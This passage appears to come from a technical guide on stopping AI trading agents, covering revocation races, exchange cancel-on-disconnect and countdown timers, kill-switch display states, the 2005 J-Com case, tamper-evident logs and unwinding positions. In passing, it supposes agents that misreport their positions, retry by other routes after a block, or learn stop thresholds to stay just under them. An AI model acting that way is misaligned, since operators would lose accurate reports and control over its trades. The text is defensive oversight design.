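*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an agent's action can still go ahead after several stops appear to have worked. A controller receives confirmation that a task has been cancelled, withdraws the task's token and sees its process end. But the task has already queued a message, and a worker on another computer picks it up and completes the action. In the paper's tests, an already scheduled action went ahead in both runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew its authority. It failed in both runs that also put a barrier at the point where the action would take effect. For a trading agent's orders, that point is the last system that can refuse them, usually the gateway, the broker or the venue.

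Isolating an agent can be much faster than stopping its trades. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA says its reference hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted boundary. However, the agent's working orders would stay live.

The last delay is at the venue, where a cancellation may have to wait behind other messages, especially in a busy market. Sending thousands of separate cancellations can lengthen the wait. CME Group's *CME Globex Market Segment Gateway Safeguards* explains that a connection undergoing "additional processing" may send only a limited number of messages, currently 15 for futures and options. If it sends more, CME logs it out and rejects the messages in transit. Where the venue offers it, a single request that cancels many orders is safer. On a blockchain, the wait for the next block may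 add to the delay.

### Orders that fill before the cancellation arrives

An order can still trade while the request to cancel it is on its way to the venue. In the carmaker example, the firm has an order to buy 400 more shares at $50 and sends a request to cancel it. The request takes 40 milliseconds to arrive. After 25 milliseconds, another trader's order to sell 150 shares reaches the venue and matches the firm's order. When the request arrives, the venue cancels the remaining 250 shares.

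The firm now owns 750 shares instead of 600. Its holding is worth $37,500 against a $20,000 hedge, so the unhedged amount has grown from $10,000 to $17,500. If the whole order had filled, there would have been nothing left to cancel. When CME's automatic service tries to cancel a filled order, CME returns the message "Too Late to Cancel", according to CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect*.

Fills that happen after the firm sends a cancel request but before the venue processes it are often bad. A buy order is most likely to fill when sellers are arriving and the price is falling, which may be why someone wants to cancel it. A faster connection shortens this window but cannot eliminate it, because the venue may still process an incoming sell order before the cancel request.

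Delay is also the reason to block new orders before cancelling existing ones, as in the two-broker example. An operator who cancelled first and took one second to block the agent would let it send another $100,000 of orders. Even when the block comes first, an order that left the gateway just before the block may reach the venue after the cancellation, particularly if the order and the cancellation travel over different connections. The gateway should therefore repeat the cancellation until every order it sent has a final status, such as filled, cancelled or rejected.

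### Stops that need no message

A firm whose network has failed may be unable to send a cancellation. Many venues therefore offer a service called cancel-on-disconnect. The firm's trading system sends the venue a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals to show that the connection works. If the heartbeats stop, the venue tries to cancel the orders sent over that connection.

At CME, the firm chooses the heartbeat interval. If CME receives nothing for longer than one interval, it sends a test message. If it still receives nothing by the end of the next interval, it closes the connection and cancels the orders. With a 30-second interval, this takes about a minute.

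Other venues differ widely:

- **MIAX Sapphire**, a US options exchange, treats one type of connection as lost after three missed heartbeats within three seconds (Mondo Visione's *MIAX Sapphire Options* (2024)).
- **Cboe Futures Exchange** cancels after two silent intervals. The minimum interval is five seconds, which means ten seconds of silence (Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*).
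- **Bybit**, a crypto exchange, waits 10 seconds by default and allows between 3 and 300 (Bybit's *Set Disconnect Cancel All*).
- **Borsa Istanbul** takes between 55 and 96 seconds, depending on the type of connection, and suspends the orders instead of cancelling them (Borsa Istanbul's *Procedure for Inactivating Orders Automatically with the Cancel on Disconnect Functionality* (2022)).

Borsa Istanbul's procedure is unusual in breaking down the delay before orders are suspended. On a connection that uses FIX, a common message format for trading, the exchange takes 45 to 49 seconds to close the connection when the heartbeat interval is 30 seconds. Its matching system then waits another 40 to 47 seconds before it suspends the orders. A firm that shortens its heartbeat interval therefore reduces only the first delay. The exchange can cut the maximum wait in its matching system from 47 seconds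 to 17, but not for one member alone.

The FIA calls cancel-on-disconnect a "best-effort" attempt and says it should be optional, because cancelling orders can increase risk as well as reduce it. The service normally cancels only the orders sent over the connection that was lost. If the firm sends its carmaker order over one connection and the fund order that hedges it over another, losing the second connection cancels the hedge but leaves the purchase order active.

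The service also does not cancel every order. CME's version leaves in place orders that stay valid until a set date or until the customer cancels them, while Cboe's can cancel them if the customer chooses that setting. During a period before the open when CME allows no cancellations, its service runs but cannot cancel orders, so the firm has to wait. CME also does not cancel orders if a backup connection takes over from the failed one.

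An orderly shutdown may not trigger the service either. CME does not cancel orders when a customer logs out normally, and neither does the crypto exchange Deribit, according to its *private/enable_cancel_on_disconnect*. Shutting an agent down properly can therefore leave orders at the venue that a crash might have cancelled. Operators should cancel the orders before logging out.

The venue may also fail to detect an agent's crash if the firm's gateway or broker holds the connection, because the gateway keeps sending heartbeats. The FIA reports that when a customer loses its connection to a broker, the broker typically cannot pass on a cancellation to the exchange, so the customer has to ask the broker for one. A retail customer's agent is usually in this position.

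Despite these weaknesses, cancel-on-disconnect is worth having for network failures. The FIA notes that it may be the only mechanical way left to remove orders after a major failure at the firm. But it does not protect against a faulty agent that stays connected, because the agent's system can send heartbeats and bad orders at the same time.

### Countdown timers on crypto exchanges

Several crypto exchanges offer a countdown that the customer must keep renewing, and they cancel the customer's orders if it reaches zero. Kraken recommends renewing a 60-second countdown every 15 to 30 seconds. BitMEX's *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout* and Binance's *Auto-Cancel All Open Orders (TRADE)*, which covers futures, give similar examples. The last column below is derived from these settings and allows for a failure at any point between two renewals.

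| Exchange | Countdown | Renewed every | Time from failure to cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 60 seconds | 15 to 30 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds |
| BitMEX | 60 seconds | 15 seconds | 45 to 60 seconds |
| Binance futures | 120 seconds | 30 seconds | 90 to 120 seconds |

Kraken's timer cancels every order on the account, but Binance's futures timer covers only one contract, so an agent that trades 20 contracts needs 20 timers.

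When Kraken's timer expires, it cancels the customer's orders and stays off until the customer restarts it. The timer for perpetual futures in Polymarket's *Set Auto-Cancel* also works only once and does not affect orders placed after it fires. If the program that renews the timer fails but the agent keeps running, the agent can send new orders as soon as the timer fires, with no timer to cancel them.

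Binance's options timer comes closer to a kill switch. According to Binance's *Set Auto-Cancel All Open Orders (Kill-Switch) Config (TRADE)*, the timer cancels open orders and rejects new ones until it receives another heartbeat or the customer turns it off. But a program that recovers by itself can lift the block by sending a heartbeat, which needs no approval from a person.

These timers are more useful if the firm's control service, rather than the agent, renews them. Anyone who wants to stop the agent can then also do so by stopping the renewals, and the timer will expire if the control service fails. This works only if the agent cannot change the timer, because at Kraken, Binance and Polymarket, setting the countdown to zero turns it off. A gateway that carries all the agent's messages can block such requests.

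Kraken advises customers to turn off their timers before scheduled maintenance, because otherwise the exchange will cancel all their orders when trading resumes. Polymarket lets each account's timer expire only ten times a day and then refuses to start another countdown, so an agent with an unreliable connection could lose its protection while the connection is still failing.

### How long to wait before treating silence as a failure

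A shorter timeout leaves orders unattended for less time after a real failure but is more likely to cancel them during a brief interruption. Cboe advises firms to base the heartbeat interval on the delay and reliability of their own connection, and Binance warns against making the countdown too short.

Suppose an agent's connection is interrupted 100 times a year for an average of 10 seconds, with longer interruptions increasingly rare (an exponential distribution). The agent has $100,000 of working orders, which fill at $2,000 a second. It cannot send new orders during an interruption, so only these orders matter.

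| Timeout | Needless cancellations | Orders that may fill in a real failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 61 a year | $10,000 |
| 10 seconds | 37 a year | $20,000 |
| 30 seconds | 5 a year | $60,000 |
| 60 seconds | 1 every four years | $100,000 |

Lengthening the timeout from 5 seconds to 30 avoids 56 needless cancellations a year but lets another $50,000 of orders fill in a real failure. If the firm loses 2 cents per dollar on those fills, the longer timeout costs $1,000 per failure. If each needless cancellation costs $50 in missed trades and lost places in the queue, the longer timeout saves $2,800 a year. It is then the better choice unless the firm expects about three or more real failures a year.

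Different orders may justify different timeouts. Where cancel-on-disconnect applies to each connection separately, the firm can send orders that open positions over a connection with a short timeout and orders that complete a hedge over a connection with a longer timeout. A brief interruption would then be more likely to cancel an order to buy new shares than an order to hedge shares the firm already owns.

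## Showing operators what has stopped and what has not

An operator who stops an agent needs to know that the command was sent and, separately, that it worked. A stop is confirmed only when evidence from every venue and broker shows that the agent can send no new orders and has no remaining orders that could trade. It is easy to mistake a commanded stop for a confirmed one because trading systems often acknowledge a cancel request before they act on it.

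### Commanded and confirmed stops

In the FIX message format, the reply to a cancel request may be "Pending Cancel". FIX Trading Community's *Order State Changes* warns that this status does not mean the order has been cancelled. In one of its examples, a firm has bought 2,000 of the 10,000 shares it ordered when it asks to cancel. Another 3,000 trade while the request is on its way, and 1,000 more while it is pending. The order's final status is "Canceled", so a display that only counted cancelled orders would miss the 6,000 shares that had traded.

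At the retail broker Interactive Brokers, an order marked "PendingCancel" may still trade, according to *Understanding Order Status Message*. An order marked "PreCancelled" may also still trade. *Order Status Value* says this status means the broker's system has accepted the cancel request, but a problem at the broker, the exchange or elsewhere is keeping it from taking effect.

A single red or green light doesn't show operators whether cancellations have finished or which orders the switch leaves in place. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch* help page, CME blocks new orders in less than a second, but cancellations may take longer. The switch does not cancel mass quotes, which market makers use to post many prices at once. It also does not cancel orders while a market is closed or during the last 30 seconds before it opens. If an operator triggers the switch 20 seconds before the open,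 the light may turn red while old orders are still waiting to trade.

At Cboe Futures Exchange, cancelling open orders is an optional part of the kill switch, according to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*. The block on new orders ends when the exchange restarts its system for the next trading segment, even if nobody has asked to lift it. A status light showing that the exchange is blocking orders can therefore be out of date by the next segment, and the firm's own block has to stay on.

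### J-Com, 8 December 2005

In 2005, Mizuho Securities sent the Tokyo Stock Exchange a request to cancel a mistaken order in time to prevent most of the loss, but the exchange's system wrongly replied that there was nothing left to cancel. A Mizuho employee had meant to sell one share of J-Com, a staffing company whose shares began trading that day, for ¥610,000, but had entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. J-Com had issued only 14,500 shares.

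The times below come from the Tokyo High Court's findings, as translated by Sumida in *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade* and set out in SOFTIC's seminar slides, *みずほ証券対東証控訴審* (2013).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:27:56 | The employee dismisses a price warning and sends the order |
| About 9:28 | Exchange staff find the order and suspect a mistake |
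| 9:29:21 | Mizuho sends a cancel request |
| 9:29:26 | The exchange's system replies that the whole order has traded, and gives the quantity as 1,822 shares |
| 9:29:46 | The exchange telephones Mizuho but gives the wrong stock code |
| 9:30:39 | The exchange calls again with the right code |
| 9:32:39 | The exchange asks about the order, which is still live, and Mizuho replies that it is dealing with it |
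| 9:33:25 | 43,535 shares have traded, three times the number that exist |
| About 9:36 | Mizuho tells the exchange that it cannot cancel the order |
| 9:37:17 | Mizuho finishes removing the order by buying the remaining shares itself |
| 9:37:25 | The exchange tells Mizuho by telephone that it will halt trading |

Because J-Com was newly listed, the exchange's system treated the ¥1 order as an order at the day's lowest permitted price, ¥572,000. It marked the order as partly executed but deleted the mark after the first round of matching. Because the mark was missing when the cancel request arrived, the system treated the whole order as traded and stopped searching for it. Mizuho tried five more times to cancel the order and three times to change it.

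The reply contradicted itself, because 1,822 shares cannot be the whole of a 610,000-share order. It also contradicted the screen, which showed Mizuho's staff that the order was still live. Within a second of the reply, a program comparing the two quantities would have found that 608,178 shares were unaccounted for.

Meanwhile, Tokyo Stock Exchange staff waited for Mizuho to cancel. When one raised the possibility of a halt, colleagues objected that it would stop other investors from trading. The exchange first publicly blamed Mizuho for entering the wrong price in its cancel request. In *To All Investors and Concerned Parties*, it later withdrew this explanation and admitted a fault in its own system.

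Mizuho lost about ¥40.7 billion (roughly €300 million) and sued the exchange for ¥41.5 billion. The Tokyo District Court awarded it ¥10.7 billion (Tokyo Stock Exchange Group, *訴訟の判決について*, 2009), and the High Court upheld that sum in July 2013 (The Japan Times, *TSE 11 billion fine to Mizuho upheld*, 2013).

The exchange's rules made it liable only for intentional or grossly negligent failures. The High Court found that it had breached its duty to provide a system that could process cancellations. The court did not consider this gross negligence, because the fault had caused no trouble for more than five years and the experts disagreed about how easy it was to find. But it did consider the failure to halt trading gross negligence, because staff could easily have seen by about 9:33:30 that the market was abnormal and could have halted it by 9:35:00.

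This time determined how the two sides divided the loss:

- Mizuho bore all the losses on trades before 9:35.
- Losses and fees on later trades came to ¥15.0 billion. The court deducted 30 per cent because Mizuho had no limit to catch an order larger than the number of shares in existence, and no second person to check an order after a warning.
- The exchange owed the remaining ¥10.5 billion, plus ¥0.2 billion for legal fees.

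Mizuho recovered about a quarter of its loss. The Supreme Court rejected both sides' appeals, according to Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc. ("TSE")* (2015). The law professor 弥永 criticised the 30 per cent deduction in *システム開発・運用と重過失* (2013), comparing Mizuho to a patient who is injured through his own carelessness and then harmed by a hospital's malpractice. A court would not normally reduce the hospital's liability on the ground that the patient caused the original injury.

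Mizuho also argued that the exchange should have acted on the contradictory reply sent at 9:29:26. The court disagreed because nobody at the exchange was reading individual messages. So only Mizuho received the clearest evidence that the cancellation had failed, and it had no power to halt the market.

### The states of a kill switch

Seven states are enough to describe a stop without hiding failures of this kind. The last column lists the evidence the display must have before it shows each state.

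| State | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Nobody has triggered the switch, and it would work | Recent successful checks of every block and cancellation route |
| Triggered | A person or a rule has ordered a stop | An entry in the control service's log |
| Cancelling | New orders are blocked and cancel requests are on their way | Confirmation of every block, and a record of each request |
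| Partly stopped | Some of the agent's trading has stopped and some has not | A live order after cancellation has failed, or an open route for new ones |
| Stopped, positions open | The agent cannot trade but the firm still holds what it bought or owes what it sold | Every block confirmed, a final status for every order, and positions from the broker |
| Stopped and flat | The agent cannot trade and no positions remain | The same evidence, with every position at zero |
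| Unknown | The evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | None; the display shows this state whenever evidence for another is lacking |

Operators need to see a separate state for each broker and venue, and an overall state that is no better than the worst of them. Suppose Broker A confirms that it has cancelled the agent's orders and Broker B does not answer. The agent has stopped at Broker A, but its overall state is unknown. If Broker B then reports a live order that it cannot cancel, the overall state becomes "partly stopped". Although this is worse news, the operator now knows which order to pursue.

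Operators must treat an agent whose status is "unknown" as not stopped. Wrongly assuming that it has stopped can leave its orders trading while nobody is watching, whereas unnecessary checks take only a few minutes. While the status is unknown, the alarm stays on and nobody may restart the agent. If the status is still unknown after a set time, such as 30 seconds, the operator should stop more than the one agent, for instance by asking the broker to block the whole account and cancel all its open orders.

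The display also has to be able to return to an earlier status. When a trade is reported late, the status changes from "stopped and flat" to "stopped, positions open". If the agent places another order, the status returns to "partly stopped", even if the display showed a complete stop a minute earlier.

### Evidence from outside the agent

An agent's own report is weak evidence that it has stopped. It may report that it has cancelled all its orders when it has only sent the requests, and it cannot report anything once its process has ended. Systems that the agent does not control provide better evidence.

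| Source | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Order gateway's log | Every order and cancel request that passed through the gateway | Orders sent by another route |
| Drop copy | Trades and, at many venues, cancellations and rejections | Errors in the venue's own messages |
| Venue's order view | Orders that are live now | Orders at other venues |
| Broker's records | Orders and positions on the account, including those from a browser | Trading through other brokers |
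| Custodian's records | Shares and cash actually held | Trades that have not settled, which can take a day or more |

The drop copy is usually the quickest check on trades. The FIA explains that venues generate it when a trade happens, whereas reports of cleared trades come later. A firm can combine the drop copies from several connections into one feed. The contents vary between venues, so the firm should check whether its feed includes cancellations as well as trades. The FIA's surveys, summarized in FIA (2019), found that drop copies were already widely available in US markets and that both traders and clearing firms used them widely.

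CME Group's *Drop Copy 4.0 Service for iLink* describes a feed that has its own dedicated path, so it can keep working when the trading connection fails. According to CME Group's *What is Drop Copy?*, the feed also carries heartbeats, which help a firm tell whether it is quiet or broken.

A drop copy repeats what the venue has reported, including any mistakes. In the J-Com case, a drop copy might have repeated the mistaken report that the whole order had traded. The live order book was correct, which is why a firm also needs the venue's order view. The FIA notes that a broker's staff may be able to use this view to confirm a cancellation for a customer.

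The firm has to arrange access to that view before an emergency, because a venue's kill switch can block the usual order status checks. While CME's switch is in force, the exchange rejects order status requests and most cancel requests from the stopped connection, according to CME Group's *Message Impact*. CME Group's *Kill Switch* guide for client systems tells firms to contact CME's command centre to confirm their orders' status.

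### Three orders without an answer

Suppose an agent starts with no shares and sends 120 orders, each to buy 100 shares at $50. All 120 count as working when a stop fires. The gateway blocks new orders and sends a cancel request for each of the 120. Ten seconds later, the venue has reported 112 orders cancelled and 5 filled, and has sent no response for the other 3.

| Outcome | Orders | Shares bought |
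|---|---|---|
| Cancelled before any shares traded | 108 | 0 |
| Cancelled after 40 shares had traded | 4 | 160 |
| Filled | 5 | 500 |
| Unanswered | 3 | 0 to 300 |
| Total | 120 | 660 to 960 |

The firm therefore owns between $33,000 and $48,000 of shares. Counting only the five filled orders would give $25,000. The operator should not sell an extra 300 shares as a precaution, because that would leave the firm short if the three orders had not traded.

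No answer does not mean that nothing happened. After a server error, Binance's *General REST API Information* warns, the execution status "is UNKNOWN and could have been a success". Binance (2024) advises customers to query the order's status, if necessary over a new connection. The operator looks up each of the three orders by its order number, first in the drop copy and then in the venue's order view:

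- **Order 1** appears in the drop copy as filled. The reply was lost on the trading connection, and the firm owns another 100 shares.
- **Order 2** is still live in the venue's order view because the cancel request never arrived. The operator cancels it through that view and waits for the venue to confirm that no shares traded.
- **Order 3** does not appear in either place, and when the gateway repeats the cancel request, the venue replies "Unknown Order".

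The third order needs the most care because the venue has no record of it, but it may still be on its way. In FIX, the venue's reply about such an order also carries the order status "Rejected", which operators can mistake for proof that the venue turned the order down. According to a developer forum reply in Binance's *FAQ*, the exchange can answer "Order does not exist" about an order that has not yet reached its database.

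For an order in the "unanswered" column, the operator checks the gateway's log. If the order never left the gateway, the operator deletes it there. Otherwise, the operator repeats the query and then phones the venue. At CME, the caller must be an authorised contact, answer security questions and know which interface the firm used to send the order, according to CME Group's *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)*. The order stays in the column until the venue confirms that it is neither holding nor still processing the order.

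In this example, the gateway's log shows that Order 3 was never sent. The final count is 113 cancelled, 6 filled and 1 never sent, and the firm owns 760 shares worth $38,000. If the broker's records also show 760 shares and the blocks are still in place, the display can change from "unknown" to "stopped, positions open". If the broker's records show 860, the count is missing a trade and the state stays "unknown".

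The check has to confirm that every order in the gateway's log has an outcome and that every order in the broker's records has a matching entry in the log. An order that appears only in the broker's records may have been placed through a browser or with a forgotten API key, in which case the agent may still be able to trade.

### What the display should show

Ten seconds after the stop, before anyone has looked up the three missing orders, the operator's screen might show the following.

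| Item | Display at 10:00:10 |
|---|---|
| State | Unknown: 3 orders unanswered |
| Trigger | Position limit, automatic, 10:00:00 |
| Scope | This agent and all its sub-agents, at every broker |
| New orders | Blocked at the gateway and the broker, both confirmed |
| Orders | 120 sent: 112 cancelled, 5 filled, 3 unanswered |
| Position | 660 to 960 shares ($33,000 to $48,000) |
| Age of figures | Orders 1 second, position 3 seconds, price 1 second |
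| Switch | Control service responding; all cancellation routes available |

An old figure, like those from Knight Capital's lagging monitoring tool, looks just like a new one. Once a figure passes a set age, the display should mark it as out of date and no longer treat it as evidence that anything has stopped.

If the system can't calculate a figure, the display should leave it blank, because a stand-in such as the price of −1 used at Citigroup can produce a total that looks right. If the price feed fails during a stop, the display can still show the position in shares.

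The screen should list every stop that applies to an agent, what it covers, who triggered it and who can lift it, because several parties may have stopped the same agent. CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* describes stops at three levels, for a single connection, a trading firm and a clearing firm, and CME enforces each independently. After a trading firm lifts its own stop, its clearing firm's stop may still be in force.

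The last row of the display should be based on actual checks of the control service, the gateway and each cancellation route. If any of these fails, the switch is no longer "ready", and someone should repair the fault before the agent needs to be stopped.

### Logs that the agent cannot change

The gateway and the control service should write the log, and the agent should have no login that lets it edit or delete entries. For each event, the log should record the time, the exact message sent or received, and the person or rule responsible. The exact message matters because early explanations can be wrong, as the Tokyo exchange's was.

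A firm can make tampering visible by giving each log entry a digital fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Someone who rewrites the whole log can recalculate the fingerprints too, so the firm should regularly send the latest fingerprint, or a copy of the log, to a separate system under a different login.

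Operators can also check what has stopped against records held by other companies. CME lets a clearing firm's risk staff produce reports of blocked, unblocked and cancelled orders, according to CME Group's *User Help System*. CQG gives each emergency cancellation a batch number that staff can use to find the cancelled orders later.

The log should also record why each order ended. CME marks kill-switch cancellations with a code that identifies them as coming from its risk management system, and Kraken's *Order lifecycle* lists a "reason" field for cancelled orders. With this information, investigators can tell which orders the switch cancelled and which the agent cancelled itself, perhaps to replace them.

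### Whom to tell, and when

The firm should tell its broker at once, because the broker can block the account and may otherwise treat the firm's later closing trades as part of the fault. The firm need not call the venue about every stop, but it should call when a cancellation fails. In Tokyo, Mizuho told the exchange that it could not cancel an order about six and a half minutes after its first attempt failed. It had earlier answered that it was dealing with the problem, which gave the exchange a reason to keep waiting.

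An operator who contacts a venue should give the instrument's code, the order number, the time of the cancel request, the reply and the quantity still live, and should ask for a specific action, such as cancelling the order or halting trading. The firm and the venue should exchange direct telephone numbers in advance. The exchange's first two calls to Mizuho, for example, reached employees who were not responsible for the trading.

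Clients can wait a little longer, but those whose money the agent trades need to know which of their orders the firm has cancelled and which positions they still hold. The firm should tell them only what it has confirmed. It should also avoid publicising a large open position, because other traders could move the price against it before the firm has dealt with it.

### What to tell the agent

The agent should receive notice of the stop only after the block is in place, because an earlier warning would give it time to send more orders. After that, it is better for the gateway to reject the agent's orders explicitly than to drop them silently, because the agent may treat a missing response as a connection fault and try another route.

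One model is CME's rejection messages, which state that the kill switch is in force and whether the trading firm, the clearing firm or the exchange imposed it. For an AI agent, the gateway's refusal can also say that this is not a technical fault and that the agent should not retry or look for another way to trade. It should not reveal how to lift the stop or the exact threshold that triggered it, since a manipulated agent could use that information to stay just below the limit next time.

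If the agent keeps running, it also needs the confirmed outcome of each order. Otherwise it may plan around 120 live orders when it has none, or overlook the 760 shares it has bought. The gateway should send it these outcomes and mark any unanswered order as unknown. The agent can then help explain what the orders were for, but its reply should not change the state shown on the operator's screen.

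## What to do with open orders, positions and unfinished strategies

Cancelling every order or selling every position that a stopped agent has left behind can increase the firm's losses. Cancelling every order removes those that limit risk as well as those that create it, and selling quickly pushes the price down.

### Which orders to cancel and which to keep

Some open orders protect the firm. A stop-loss, for example, sells a holding if the price falls to a set level, or buys back a short position if the price rises to one. If an operator cancels the stop-loss but the firm keeps the position, nothing limits the loss until someone acts. Cancelling the second half of a hedge similarly leaves the first half exposed.

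Suppose the agent in the carmaker example has several orders at its brokers when someone stops it. The firm owns 600 shares at $50 and is short 200 units of the fund at $100.

| Working order | Result if it executes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 400 shares at $50 | The firm owns 1,000 shares and its hedge is $30,000 too small | Cancel |
| Sell 100 fund units short | The hedge matches the 600 shares | Keep |
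| Sell another 200 fund units short, for shares not yet bought | The hedge is $20,000 too large | Cancel |
| Sell 1,000 shares if the price falls to $45 | The firm sells 400 shares it does not own | Reduce to 600 shares |
| Sell 600 shares if the price rises to $55 | The firm takes its profit but keeps the short fund position | Cancel |

A workable rule is to cancel every open order unless executing it would reduce the risk of positions the firm already holds. If nobody can tell what an order is for, the operator should cancel it. The gateway or a person has to judge each order from the firm's own records, not from the agent's description of it.

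The rule concerns risk rather than position size. The FIA notes that a kill switch may let risk-reducing orders through while blocking those that increase risk. But a gateway that checks each position separately, as it does for reduce-only orders, would reject the sale of the 100 fund units that complete the hedge and allow the sale of all 600 shares, which would leave the fund position unprotected. To judge an order correctly, the gateway needs information on which positions belong together.

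An operator should also check any stop-loss that stays in place, because the faulty agent may have set the stop price. A stop at $49.90 would sell the shares at the first small dip. A stop-loss also doesn't guarantee the sale price. If the carmaker's shares close at $48 and open the next morning at $40, a stop at $45 sells at about $40.

A venue's kill function may cancel protective orders along with the rest. If the venue lets firms cancel orders one connection at a time, a firm can avoid this by sending its protective orders over a separate connection. Otherwise, someone has to re-enter them under a login the agent cannot use, and the position is unprotected until then.

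### Stop-losses that stop with the software

Some stop-losses exist only in the trading firm's software, which watches the price and sends an order when the price reaches the chosen level. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, describe what happened when such software stopped doing this. They studied four crypto-trading agents run by their own company, Hygentra. Each position had a declared stop-loss and profit target, and the company's execution engine was supposed to carry them out.

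A configuration change during an infrastructure migration disabled both from 13 to 25 August 2026. The agents had been placing real orders since July. Bitcoin rose by more than 7 per cent on each of two days during the outage. Thirty positions closed by other means, mainly through routines that reconcile the company's records with the venue's.

The affected trades happened to make money for two of the agents. One agent's returns, summed over all its trades in six and a half months, were 9.9 percentage points with those trades and −4.7 without them. If the market had moved the other way, the trades could have made the losses that the missing stops were meant to prevent.

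Unplanned exits were common even outside the outage. Over the whole period, 12.3 per cent of the 2,627 positions closed because of either reconciliation, a venue event or the end of a run, rather than the agent's own exit rules. Most of those positions were simulated, so the figure is only a rough guide to live trading.

Before ending an agent's process, operators need to know where each stop-loss is held. A stop-loss is safer at the broker or venue, or in a separate program that keeps running after the agent stops.

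### A record of every open strategy

To apply the rule for cancelling orders, the firm has to know what each order is for. It therefore needs a record of every open strategy, starting before the first order goes out. For the carmaker trade, the record might look like this after the agent has bought 600 shares and sold 200 fund units.

| Entry | Carmaker trade |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Profit if the carmaker does better than its industry |
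| Legs (the separate positions in the trade) | Buy 1,000 shares at Broker A; 600 bought |
| Hedges | Sell 100 fund units at Broker B for every 200 shares; 200 sold |
| Deadlines | Finish buying by Friday; close before the carmaker reports results on Tuesday |
| Remaining steps | Buy 400 shares, sell 300 fund units |
| Largest acceptable loss | $2,000 |
| Default exit | Balance the two halves, then close both in step over one hour |
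| Who may change the exit | Independent risk officer |

A position's purpose matters because what looks like a bet may be a hedge against losses elsewhere. Deadlines include the dates when an option expires, a futures contract requires delivery or a lender can demand borrowed shares back. An agent that trades on a blockchain also needs entries for any loans and pool deposits.

Operators must be able to read this record without the agent, which may have lost access to its model or may be the source of the fault. Even an agent that still responds may misreport its position. If it reports the 1,000 shares it intended to buy instead of the 600 it bought, an operator who relies on that figure when closing the position will sell 400 too many.

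Software engineers face a related problem when long jobs fail halfway. Their "saga" method divides a job into small steps and gives each one a compensating action that undoes its effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM, an earlier version for AI agents, for relying on prompts to find what those compensating actions need as inputs, because the model may invent the inputs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding on the compensating action when authorising the original one.

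Research offers few working examples of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep lasting memories, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that people can find everything that followed from a record that proves wrong. A trading firm would therefore link each order to its strategy record.

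A sale has its own costs and does not exactly undo a purchase, so the saga method needs one change for trading. A default exit needs limits on price, speed and quantity as well as an instruction to sell.

The gateway can refuse orders for any strategy that lacks a record, and it should update the quantities in each record from the brokers' reports. The agent can propose a strategy and describe its purpose, but it should not be able to change the default exit. An agent that opens hundreds of strategies a day cannot wait for someone to review each one, so the firm can approve a template for each type of trade and let the agent fill in the instruments and amounts.

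The record also has to keep strategies that share an account separate. If one strategy owns 600 shares of a stock and another is short 200, the broker shows a single position of 400. An operator who sees only that figure cannot tell how much belongs to the faulty agent.

If a strategy is still unfinished at its deadline, the system can cancel any remaining orders. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) lists as an open question how to apply such deadlines to agents without aborting legitimate long-running work. In trading, a deadline is also only a partial answer, because a position in shares does not expire as an order can. The system should therefore also alert a person, who decides whether to use the default exit.

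### Five choices for positions

A firm can hold a position, hedge it, close it gradually or immediately, or sell it as a block to a single buyer.

| Choice | When it is right | Main drawback | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The position is small or well hedged, the market is closed, or the firm's own trades have distorted the price | The price can move against the firm | Operator on duty, until a set review time |
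| Hedge | The position is too large to sell quickly, but a related instrument trades heavily | Some risk remains, and the hedge must be closed later | Independent risk officer |
| Close gradually | The firm does not want the position and the market is working normally | The unsold part stays at risk | Operator if the default exit allows it, otherwise the risk officer |
| Sell as a block | The position is large for the market and the firm has little time | The buyer demands a discount | Senior management and the risk officer |
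| Flatten at once | The position is tiny for the market, or its possible loss is intolerable | The firm accepts whatever price is available | Operator for small positions, otherwise the risk officer |

The trader who ran the strategy should advise on the decision but not make it, because a trader with a losing position has a reason to wait for it to recover. If the person authorized to decide does not answer by a set time, the default exit should begin.

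Often the best first step is for the firm to balance its existing positions. In the carmaker example, it could sell 200 shares or short another 100 fund units, then hold both the shares and the short position while it investigates.

A hedge has to match the risk that remains. After Knight Capital's accident, hedging with an index would have done little to reduce the firm's risk, which came mainly from individual stocks.

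### The cost of selling quickly or slowly

*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) provides the standard way to choose how fast to sell. Selling quickly has a high market impact, because the seller's own orders push the price down. Selling more slowly reduces that impact but leaves the unsold shares exposed to other price movements for longer. The method seeks the schedule with the lowest expected cost for a given level of uncertainty about the result.

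Their model divides the sale into short periods. In each period, the firm sells *n* units at a price reduced by *h*, which depends on the selling speed, and holds *x* units afterwards. Leaving aside any lasting effect on the price, the formulas are:

expected cost = sum over all periods of *n* × *h*

variance of cost = volatility² × sum over all periods of (*x*² × length of period)

If the firm sells at an even pace and impact rises in proportion to speed, these become:

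expected cost = impact rate × position² ÷ (daily volume × days taken)

standard deviation = daily volatility × position × √(days taken ÷ 3)

The impact rate is the cost of selling at full participation, which means selling as fast as the whole market normally trades. The standard deviation measures how far the actual cost typically differs from the expected cost. The 3 appears because the holding shrinks steadily to zero, so the average of its square is one-third of the square of its starting size.

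Suppose an agent holds a $50 million position in a share with a daily volume of $1 billion, daily volatility of 2 per cent and an impact cost of 1 per cent when trading at 100 per cent of normal volume. Selling over one day means trading at 5 per cent of normal volume, which costs 5 per cent of 1 per cent of $50 million, or $25,000. Selling over one-sixteenth of a day, about 24 minutes in the US, means trading at 80 per cent of normal volume.

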